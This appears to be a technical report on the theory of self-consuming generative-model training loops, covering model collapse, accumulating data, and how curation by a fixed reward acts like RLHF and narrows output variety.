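# The theory of self-consuming training loops with curated data

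## How models come to be trained on their own filtered output

In a self-consuming training loop, each new generative model (a program that produces text, images or other data) learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier ones. Some developers set up these loops on purpose, because model output is cheap to produce and good human data is scarce. Others create them by accident when they scrape the web for training data and collect generated pictures and articles that people have posted. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures from several older image generators in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset that developers use to train new generators.

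Much of this output is filtered before it becomes training data. People post the pictures they like and discard the rest, and companies score their models' answers and keep the good ones. The theory began with unfiltered loops, and its first results were discouraging. Filtering changes the mathematics considerably, but it doesn't always improve the outcome.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts with an everyday example from the image service Midjourney. A user types a prompt, gets four images back, and asks for a larger version of one. Only these enlarged images enter JourneyDB, a public dataset. Anyone who trains a new image generator on JourneyDB is therefore training it on Midjourney images that users selected.

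A language model can go through the same cycle with no people in it. Suppose a company wants its model to explain medical leaflets better. The model writes eight answers to each of 10,000 questions. A second language model acts as a judge, which means it scores or compares outputs in place of a human reader. It reads each set of eight alongside a written list of criteria and picks the best answer. The company trains the first model further on the 10,000 winners, then repeats the process with the improved model.

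A round is one pass of generating, selecting and retraining. The curator is whoever or whatever does the selecting, such as the Midjourney user, the judge, or a verifier, which only accepts or rejects each output. Often the curator is a reward model, a network trained on recorded human judgements to predict how much a person would like a given output. For example, a reward model trained on people's ratings picked the images for the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, and some of those images were synthetic.

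The theory tracks how the loop changes the model's output distribution $p_t$, which gives the probability of each possible output $x$ after $t$ rounds. Each round turns $p_t$ into $p_{t+1}$ in two steps.

The first step is selection. The usual model of it gives every output a reward $r(x)$, the score by which the curator chooses, but lets the choice be noisy. For two candidates this is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952: the curator prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ with probability $e^{r(x_1)}/(e^{r(x_1)}+e^{r(x_2)})$. Luce's choice rule extends it to a pool of $K$ candidates:

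$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

If one of four images has reward 1 and the other three have reward 0, the better image wins with probability 2.72/5.72, or 48 per cent, and each of the others wins 17 per cent of the time. If the better image's reward is 3 instead, it wins 87 per cent of the time. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to all four rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Over many picks, selection multiplies the probability of each output by a factor called its curation weight, which is above one for outputs the curator favours and below one for the rest.

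Retraining comes second, and nearly all of the theory assumes that it works by maximum likelihood: out of all the distributions the model could represent, training finds the one that gives the kept outputs the highest average log-probability. There is an equivalent way to put this. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution $p$ stands in for another distribution $q$:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

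The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $p$ gives zero probability to something that happens under $q$. The order of the two distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Maximum likelihood picks the $p$ with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of the training data.

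With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the new model copies the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. Without a filter, the kept outputs follow $p_t$, so $p_{t+1} = p_t$ and the distribution never changes. Any problems in real unfiltered loops must therefore come from finite samples and imperfect learners.

### Why an unfiltered loop decays

Finite samples alone are enough to cause the damage. The simplest example uses a Gaussian, the bell curve defined by its mean and variance. We draw $n$ numbers from it, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, discard them, and repeat the process with $n$ fresh numbers from the new curve.

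The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because maximum likelihood measures the sample's spread around its own mean, which is closer to the sample than the true mean is. The average shortfall is exactly one part in $n$, so each round keeps a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the variance. With $n = 100$, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, remains after 100 rounds, and 0.7 per cent after 500. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. With $n = 1{,}000$, about 90 per cent remains after 100 rounds.

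The average overstates what a typical run retains, because a few runs in which the variance grew pull it up. At $n = 100$, the median run has only about 13 per cent of its original variance left after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each refit moves the mean by a random step. After any number of rounds, the expected squared displacement equals the expected variance lost, here 63 per cent of the original.

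The standard correction for the bias, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, keeps the variance level on average, but the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Alemohammad and colleagues proved this, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows it for any sample size of at least three. It happens because random percentage changes that average out to zero still compound to a loss. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original value.

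*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this decay widely known as model collapse. The paper explains how it happens with discrete outputs. If a model gives a rare answer once in 200 times, and the next model trains on 100 samples of its output, there is a 61 per cent chance that the answer is missing from those samples. Once it is missing, no later model can bring it back. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, and after enough rounds only one output remains. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its probability at the start.

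They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned successors on text from their predecessors. Performance on the original test text got worse, though later models still learned part of the task. These later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a long tail of errors that the first model would never have produced. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

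Alemohammad and colleagues found much the same with images. In one experiment they trained a series of face generators, each only on faces generated by the one before, and a faint cross-hatched artefact grew stronger with every generation. They concluded that without enough fresh real data in each round, either the quality or the variety of the output declines.

### Replacing data or keeping it

All of these loops discard old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model instead trains on the original human data plus the output of all earlier models. The share of human data still shrinks towards zero, but the damage stays bounded.

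They proved this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship and then generates noisy labels for its successor. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, and after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first fit. If data accumulate, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool. Error is measured as a square, so round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much as the first round. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the total error stays within about 1.64 times that of the first fit.

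The effect of accumulation is confounded with that of data size, since later models also get more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a loop that discards old data but generates ever larger synthetic sets, $i$ times the original size in round $i$. Error in this loop still grows without limit, but slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds the threshold for a Gaussian random walk, where the loop stays near the truth if the synthetic sample grows slightly faster than linearly with the round number. The same sum accounts for the error in all of these cases.

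| Training data in round $i$ | Error added in round $i$ | Total after 10 rounds | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic set, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| New synthetic set, size growing as $i$ | $1/i$ | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| New synthetic set, size growing as $i^{1.5}$ | $1/i^{1.5}$ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Everything so far | $1/i^2$ | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

*(Error in multiples of the first round's; the middle two rows are approximate.)*

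Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Collapse or Thrive?* that when data accumulate, the Gaussian's expected variance settles at $\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})/(\pi/\sqrt{n})$ of its original value. For $n = 100$ that is 98.4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent and still falling when new data replace the old. Because computing budgets are limited, they also tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of fixed size. Test error then fell between the other two cases and typically levelled off.

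Experiments on neural networks have mostly given similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test error rose over the rounds when they replaced the earlier data with newly generated data, and held steady or fell when they added the new data to the old. For image models called variational autoencoders, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

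Researchers disagree about whether a loss that levels off counts as collapse. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the gap between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped growing. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced the disagreement to definitions, of which they found eight in the literature. They also dispute how realistic the experiments that delete earlier data are. In this report, model collapse means a progressive loss of quality or variety, and a loss that levels off is called bounded.

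### When contaminated training still reaches the truth

A proof that damage stays bounded is weaker than a proof of consistency, which means that the estimate approaches the truth as data grow. Work from 2025 and 2026 has established when unfiltered loops are consistent.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied the case with no new human data. Training starts with $n$ real samples, and each round adds $n$ synthetic ones without deleting any. After $T$ rounds, only one sample in $T+1$ is real. Even so, the model's error remains of the same order as that of a single fit to $n$ real samples, provided $n$ grows at least like a power of the logarithm of $T$, which is very slow growth. This result depends on assumptions, for instance that the model's log-probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters and that all models in the family can produce the same outputs. Barzilai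 and Shamir also constructed families that don't meet such conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the second is likely to fail, even though the original data is still in the pool.

The web keeps receiving new human data, mixed with synthetic data that nobody can reliably distinguish from it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a Gaussian repeatedly fitted to such a mixture converges to the truth. In each round, the real share of the new batch is multiplied by that batch's weight in the whole pool, and the fit converges if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. With equal batches, the weight in round $t$ is roughly $1/t$, so any constant real share above zero is enough. A share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ is also enough, but with one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the error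 levels off above zero.

A loop that passes the test can still take a very long time to converge. When the synthetic share $s$ of each new batch is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls as fast as it would with purely real data, up to a constant factor. Above one half, the decline slows sharply. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at $s = 0.9$ and about $10^{15}$ times as much at $s = 0.99$, which is infeasible in practice.

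The threshold at one half comes from estimating a Gaussian mean. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) proved a bound that covers many kinds of model. If a model's error on clean data shrinks like $n^{-p}$, then after $t$ rounds of the contaminated loop its error shrinks at least as fast as the slower of $t^{-p}$ and $t^{-(1-s)}$, with an extra logarithmic factor when the two rates are equal. Estimating a mean has $p = 1/2$, which puts the switch between the two rates at $s = 1/2$, matching Turgeman and Tirer's threshold. A model that learns more slowly from clean data can tolerate more contamination before contamination determines the rate in the bound.

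Two more terms help describe where a loop ends up. A fixed point is a distribution (or a parameter value) that another round leaves unchanged. A contraction is a rule that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a constant factor each time it is applied. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" is a contraction with fixed point 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, and the gap to 2 halves at every step. A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from any starting point.

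Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) give a real example in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, but for numerical reasons they stop slightly early and leave a trace of noise. In a loop that trains each model on a mix of fresh real data and the latest model's output, this noise builds up from round to round. If half the data is fresh, each round reduces the distance to the fixed point, the distribution where the loop settles, to at most 71 per cent of its previous value. After ten rounds, at most about 3 per cent of the original distance remains. But the fixed point is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real data, even if every model learns perfectly. Fast, reliable convergence is therefore not evidence that the loop is converging to the real data distribution.

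### What a filter adds

Wang and colleagues point out that the loop also converges to the wrong distribution if the "real" data come from a fixed biased source. It reaches the biased distribution as fast as it would have reached the true one. A curator introduces bias too, but applies it again in every round, to output that earlier rounds have already filtered.

Alemohammad and colleagues ran an early test of training on filtered output. To imitate people picking out good images, they made their models sample closer to their most typical outputs. With handwritten digits, the unfiltered loop produced illegible scrawls by the tenth generation. The filtered loop kept the digits legible, but they converged towards a single version of each numeral, and variety disappeared faster. A curator with outside knowledge may do better. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*,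 retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if a human or a stronger model checks the data first.

So it is not obvious whether selection stops the decay, under what conditions it might, or whether it merely trades a loss of quality for a loss of variety. Filtering also gives the loop a direction, set by the curator's reward $r$, whereas an unfiltered loop drifts at random. People wanted outputs of high true value $u$, meaning good by their own standard and not just by the curator's score. If $r$ differs even slightly from $u$, it is unclear what kind of outputs the loop will move towards when it applies $r$ a hundred times.

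## Selection by one fixed reward

Ferbach and colleagues analyzed the simplest filtered loop, in which one curator applies a fixed reward function and the model trains only on the outputs the curator selects. They proved that the average reward of the model's outputs rises each round until the model produces only its own highest-scoring outputs. The proof assumes a learner much better than any real one.

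### The curation weight

Suppose the model draws a pool of $K$ candidates and the curator keeps one. To be the one kept, an output $x$ has to fill one of the $K$ places in the pool and then win. It fills any given place with probability $p_t(x)$. Its chance of winning depends on the other $K-1$ candidates, which are random, so we average over them. The $K$ places are interchangeable, so the total is $K$ times the figure for one place. A learner that copies the distribution of the winners exactly therefore ends the round with

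$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+S}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over the other $K-1$ candidates, and the average is over random draws of those candidates from $p_t$. The factor $H(x)$ is the curation weight. The fraction inside the average is $K$ times a probability, so the weight lies between 0 and $K$. A curator who chooses between two candidates can therefore at most double an output's probability in one round, however good the output is. With $K=1$ the curator has only one candidate, so every weight is 1.

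Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $K=2$, the best output is chosen over the worst 88 per cent of the time, over the middle one 73 per cent of the time, and over a copy of itself half the time. Its curation weight is $2 \times (0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.6, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.16. The same calculation raises the middle output's probability from 0.30 to 0.37 and lowers the worst output's from 0.60 to 0.47.

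Larger pools select more strongly, and the formula also gets simpler. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$, the bottom becomes the average of $e^{r}$ over the pool. In a very large pool, this is almost the same as the average over everything the model produces. The randomness drops out, and

$$p_{t+1}(x) \;\to\; p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} \qquad \text{as } K\to\infty$$

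This operation, called an exponential tilt, multiplies every probability by $e^{r}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. It requires only that the average of $e^r$ be finite. In the example, the multiplication gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15. Dividing by that sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The best output's share more than triples in one round, which is impossible with a pool of two or three.

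*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same pick-one-of-$K$ rule as a way to choose a model's answers without retraining. With a pool of $K$, the KL divergence between the exact tilt and the result of one round is at most $\log(1 + c/K)$, where $c$ is the variance of $e^r$ divided by the square of its mean. In general, no bound can shrink faster than $1/K$. For the three outputs, $c$ is 0.78, so a pool of 78 brings the divergence below 0.01.

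When a curator has stronger preferences, the pool must be far larger for the tilt to be accurate, because the curator can't pick an excellent output that isn't in the pool. If rewards span a range of 10 instead of 2, the worst-case guarantee for the same accuracy requires about half a million candidates. So the tilt describes curation well when there are many candidates and preferences are mild, but poorly when a Midjourney user with strong opinions chooses from four images.

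The table follows the example over several rounds.

| Round | Pairs ($K=2$): rewards 0, 1, 2 | Very large $K$: rewards 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.21, 0.44, 0.35 | 0.01, 0.13, 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.34, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.89 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

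*(Rounded, so some rows do not sum to exactly one.)*

With a pool of two outputs, the best output needs eight rounds to pass the share it reaches in three with a very large pool. A small pool slows the loop and changes the intermediate distributions, but the loop still converges to the same final distribution.

The middle output's share rises at first and then falls. Its reward is always 1, but its curation weight depends on the other outputs in the pool. With a very large pool, an output's share grows exactly when its $e^{r}$ is above the current average. The middle output's $e^{r}$ is 2.72, while the average rises from 2.15 at the start to 3.84 after one round. An output that the curator quite likes can therefore spread for several rounds and still vanish in the end.

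### Reinforcement learning by imitation

Repeated tilts add up. If one large-$K$ round multiplies each probability by $e^{r}$, then $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$, and

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, developers adjust the language model to earn a high score from a reward model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$. The adjusted model $p$ should maximise

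$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $p$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is again an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a proof that takes one line. Call the tilted distribution $p_\beta$, and let $Z$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under $p_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

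The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $p = p_\beta$, so $p_\beta$ is the unique optimum.

Matching the two exponents gives $\beta = 1/t$. As Ferbach and colleagues point out, $t$ rounds of large-pool curation therefore produce the same distribution as RLHF with KL penalty $1/t$. In the example, with $\beta = 1/3$, the starting distribution scores 0.50 on the RLHF objective. A model that always gives the best output has an average reward of 2, but the KL penalty for dropping all other outputs lowers its score to 1.23. The loop's distribution after three rounds scores 1.28, which is the maximum.

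Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising because the two procedures look so different. RLHF uses the score of every output to push the model towards some outputs and away from others. In the loop's retraining step, the model imitates the selected outputs as it would any other text or pictures, without using scores or rejected outputs.

The curated training set already encodes the reward in how often each output appears. After one large-$K$ round on the three outputs, the best one makes up 34 per cent of the training set instead of 10 per cent. A model that reproduces those frequencies learns the curator's preferences even though no example carries a score. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. If a model trains by maximum likelihood on samples from a distribution $q$, each weighted by $w(x)$,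 it fits the distribution proportional to $q(x)\,w(x)$. A developer could therefore keep every output, weight each one by $e^{r}$, and train towards the same distribution that a curator would produce by selecting from a very large pool.

Shu and colleagues also prove the many-round version of the identity, which they describe as standard. In reinforcement learning theory, the procedure is called policy mirror descent. The loop is therefore an old algorithm, but the new element is that people can run it by accident, as with the Midjourney images, without writing down a reward or choosing a penalty.

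In practice, though, an RLHF developer picks $\beta$ and keeps it fixed, while the loop's effective penalty falls with each round, from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It reaches 0.05 after twenty rounds and keeps falling as long as the loop runs. A more decisive curator has the same effect as more rounds. If all reward differences double, a large-$K$ loop needs half as many rounds to reach the same distribution.

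The equivalence also requires a model that can represent the tilted distribution. If it can't, the two methods give different approximations, because they measure the error in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood minimises $D_{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)$, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out outputs that the target contains. The RLHF objective minimises $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$, which heavily penalises a model for producing outputs that the target almost never produces.

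### Why the reward keeps rising

The tilt formula covers only very large pools. To handle pools of any size, Ferbach and colleagues track the average of $e^{r}$. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward the initial model can reach. More exactly, it is the smallest number that the reward of the initial model's outputs never exceeds, apart from events of probability zero. Their Lemma 2.2 gives a minimum gain for every round:

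$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The gain in reward from selection is large when the variance of the reward across outputs is large, and zero when all outputs earn the same reward.

The proof starts with a single pool. Write $a_i$ for $e^{r(x_i)}$. The curator picks candidate $i$ with probability $a_i$ divided by the sum of all the $a$'s, so the winner's expected value is $\sum a_i^2 / \sum a_i$. A candidate picked blindly would have the expected value $\sum a_i / K$. The advantage of the curator over blind choice comes out exactly as

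$$\frac{\sum a_i^2}{\sum a_i} - \frac{\sum a_i}{K} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2}{K\sum a_i}$$

For a pool with rewards 0 and 2, the values of $a$ are 1 and 7.39. The winner's expected value is 6.63 and the blind average is 4.19. The difference is 2.43, which matches the formula. This advantage is never negative because the formula's squared terms can't be.

Two more steps finish the argument. No $a_i$ exceeds $e^{r_*}$, so the sum in the denominator is at most $K e^{r_*}$. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, and a pool contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Putting these in gives the lemma. (Several inequality signs in the printed proof point the wrong way, but the argument is sound.)

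The bound is loose because it treats every pool as containing only perfect outputs. In the example with $K=2$, it guarantees that the average of $e^r$ rises by at least 0.25 in the first round, but the average actually rises by 0.50.

The average of $e^r$ can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its gains over all rounds have a finite sum. Each gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink to zero.

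A second lemma rules out a loop that gets stuck on mediocre outputs, which zero variance alone would allow. For any threshold, the probability that an output's reward is at or above it never falls from one round to the next, because such outputs win contests at least in proportion to how often they are sampled. The initial model has some chance of producing an output with reward close to $r_*$, and later models have at least the same chance. While the average of $e^{r}$ stays below $e^{r_*}$ by some fixed margin, the rewards must therefore vary enough for the first lemma to guarantee another gain of at least a fixed size. That can happen only finitely many times, so the average converges to $e^{r_*}$.

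The result about thresholds also implies that the average of $r$ itself cannot fall, because no threshold becomes harder to clear. A rise in the average of $e^{r}$ would not be enough to show this, since $e^{r}$ gives great weight to a few excellent outputs. For the large-$K$ loop, Shu and colleagues show that the average reward rises at a rate exactly equal to the variance of the reward, if the number of rounds is treated as continuous. In the example, the average goes from 0.50 to 1.06, 1.59 and 1.85, and the steps get smaller as fewer bad outputs remain to be discarded.

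### Where the loop ends

Theorem 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues identifies the limit. Take the initial distribution, delete every output whose reward is below $r_*$, and rescale what is left:

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=r_*]}{P_0(r=r_*)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $P_0(r=r_*)$ is the chance that the initial model produces a top-scoring output. The theorem is that $D_{KL}(p_*\,\|\,p_t)$ goes to zero.

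The proof uses the fact that, within a round, an output's curation weight depends only on its reward. The probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards therefore change by the same factor in every round, and their ratio stays constant. Among the top-scoring outputs, $p_t$ is thus always a scaled copy of $p_0$, and the divergence simplifies to $-\log P_t(r=r_*)$. In the example with a very large pool, the divergence falls from 2.30 at the start to 0.15 after three rounds.

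The last step is to show that the probability of a top-scoring output approaches one. With finitely many possible outputs, this follows from the lemma because there is a gap between the best reward and the second best. With a continuum of outputs, the proof must also rule out probability accumulating just below the top reward without reaching it. Top-scoring outputs have a curation weight at least as large as that of any near-top output, so whenever the near-top region gains probability, top-scoring outputs gain at least a fixed fraction, $P_0(r=r_*)$, of that amount. If their probability leveled off below one, it would have to keep rising by at least a fixed amount, which is impossible.

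In the limit, all outputs have the same reward, but the outputs themselves can still differ. Ferbach and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane that form several clusters and a reward that is equally high around four of them. The theory predicts that all four clusters remain in the limit, and a diffusion model trained in such a loop converged to this pattern. The variance of the reward fell to about zero while the points stayed widely spread. A pass-or-fail test would have the same effect, since all passing answers receive the same reward.

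Exact ties are fragile when the reward is a real-valued score from a neural network. Suppose two answers are equally common and one scores 0.01 higher. One large-$K$ round shifts the odds by only 1 per cent, but after 100 rounds the odds are 2.7 to 1, and after 1,000 they are about 22,000 to 1. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the convergence theorem to noisy raters who disagree. They also prove that this kind of instability is general, since small bounded changes in the reward can change the limit abruptly for both finite and infinite pools. The limit of a very long loop can therefore depend on digits of the score that have no intended meaning, although over ten or twenty rounds only larger differences matter.

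The loop has many fixed points. A distribution is a fixed point if and only if all its outputs have the same reward, and that reward can be low. A model that only ever gives the worst of the three answers doesn't change, because the curator has nothing better to choose. But if it gives a better answer even once in a million times, that answer starts to become more common. Unlike a contraction, the loop ends at a distribution that depends on the initial model, because selection can't add outputs that the initial model never produces.

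### What the proof assumes about the reward and the learner

The reward has to be bounded, which rules out cases like a normally distributed reward, where rewards have no upper limit and $r_*$ does not exist. This assumption is mild because pixel values lie in a fixed range, so any continuous reward on images has a maximum.

The theorem, unlike the lemma, also assumes that the initial model has a positive probability of producing a top-scoring output. Suppose instead that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the maximum has probability zero. The average reward still climbs towards 1, but the distribution concentrates on outputs with rewards ever closer to 1 and never settles on a limit of the required kind. The assumption always holds for text of limited length, because there are only finitely many possible outputs, so at least one of those the model can produce must have the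 highest reward.

Convergence is slow if the best answers start with a tiny probability. Shu and colleagues' bound for the large-$K$ case implies that if these answers start at one in a million and score at least 1 point more than all others, they make up over half the output by round 14. With a lead of only 0.1, this can take about 140 rounds. Small pools also slow convergence. With pairs, the probability can at most double each round, so passing half the output from the same start takes at least 19 rounds, however large the lead.

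The remaining assumptions, unlimited model capacity and exact training, are much further from practice. Ferbach and colleagues acknowledge that they consider a perfect learner. With finite samples, the loop could lose a one-in-a-million answer by chance before selection favoured it.

These assumptions also limit what the theorem shows about model collapse. With a perfect learner, an unfiltered loop never changes, so there is no decay for the curator to prevent. The theorem isolates the effect of selection, which raises the reward and removes variety because every output that isn't tied for the best score disappears in the end. It doesn't show whether a curator can also repair the errors of an imperfect learner. It also doesn't show that quality improves by any measure other than $r$, which reaches its maximum whether or not people would agree with it.

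### Experiments without real data

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on points in the plane, where training takes little enough compute to start from scratch in every round. In each round, a small diffusion model generated 10,000 points, and pairwise choices reduced them to 5,000. In one test, the real data formed eight clusters, and the reward fell with distance from the centre of one of them, except that it was constant within a radius of 1. This constant region was meant to give the best outputs positive probability, as the theorem requires, and so prevent the loop from shrinking to a single point. After eight rounds, the model had collapsed onto the favoured cluster. In another test, the data formed two interlocking crescents, and the reward was a classifier's probability for one of them. Points from that crescent dominated the output within five rounds.

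The larger experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The initial generator was a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models, trained on the 50,000 real training images. In each round the current model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. The paper doesn't report the pool size $K$, though these numbers would fit pools of 20. The scores came from an image classifier with 92.39 per cent test accuracy.

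In the first experiment, the reward was 5 times the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane. When a clear aeroplane was compared with a clear non-aeroplane, the aeroplane was therefore 148 times as likely to be chosen. Over ten rounds, in a single run, the average reward rose steadily and aeroplanes displaced the other nine classes. This was to be expected with such a strong preference. Even if the curator saw only two pictures at a time, an ideal learner starting with equal classes would produce about 96 per cent aeroplanes after five rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports separate CIFAR-10 runs in which honest curation for aeroplanes also made that class grow from round to round.

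In the second experiment, the reward did not specify a class. It was 15 times the classifier's confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigned to the most likely class. Images of a cat and a truck therefore got the same reward if the classifier was equally confident in both. Ferbach and colleagues ran this loop three times independently, for 20 rounds each, with similar results. Average confidence rose throughout, as the lemma predicts, but the class proportions also became more and more unequal.

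This happens because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so preferring pictures it is confident about indirectly favours certain classes. Even a small difference in confidence can matter. Suppose the classifier is typically 97 per cent confident about trucks and 93 per cent confident about cats. The difference in reward is $15 \times 0.04 = 0.6$, which in a large pool multiplies the ratio of trucks to cats by 1.8 in each round. After five rounds, equal numbers become 20 trucks for every cat. A developer who used confidence to select clear, recognisable pictures would have no reason to expect this, and might well not notice until most of the cat pictures were gone.

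The individual pictures did not obviously get worse. Ferbach and colleagues found that precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose in both experiments. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, got much worse. They attribute the worse FID mostly to the unequal classes and only partly to the quality of individual pictures. The aeroplane run supports this explanation, because its FID levelled off when the share of aeroplanes reached its maximum. A developer who inspected pictures one at a time could therefore have concluded that the filter was working well.

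These runs agree with the direction of the theory's predictions but don't test the exact predictions. Training a generator from scratch takes about 20 hours on one A100 GPU, so Ferbach and colleagues instead fine-tuned the previous model in each round. Each fine-tuning used a million training images, counting repeats, or 400 passes over the 2,500 winners. These conditions are far from the theory's perfect learner with unlimited data, so the results are some evidence that the rise in reward and the loss of variety don't depend on ideal conditions, at least over 20 rounds and with a curator that has strong preferences.

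## Mixing in data from outside the loop

A developer can add data from outside the loop in every round, such as human writing or samples from an earlier model. This is called reference data, and its distribution is written $p_{\text{ref}}$. If a share $s$ of each training set is synthetic, a perfect learner ends the round with

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

where $H$ is the curation weight. Many papers use the ratio $\lambda$ of synthetic to reference data instead, so that $s = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. One part synthetic to two parts reference is $\lambda = 1/2$, or $s = 1/3$.

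When $s = 1$, the loop is purely synthetic, and everything but the top-scoring outputs disappears. For any smaller $s$, every round includes reference data, so an output's probability never falls below $1-s$ times its reference value, however much the curator dislikes it.

### Unfiltered loops with real data

Without a curator, every weight is 1, and each round multiplies the difference between the model and the reference by $s$, the fraction of the data that is synthetic. If half the data is synthetic, about 0.1% of the original difference remains after ten rounds.

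*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) analyzes models that, like real ones, can't represent every distribution. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that best fit unlimited real data. A model with these parameters is also the best fit to its own samples, so $\theta^*$ is a fixed point of retraining on any mixture of real and generated data.

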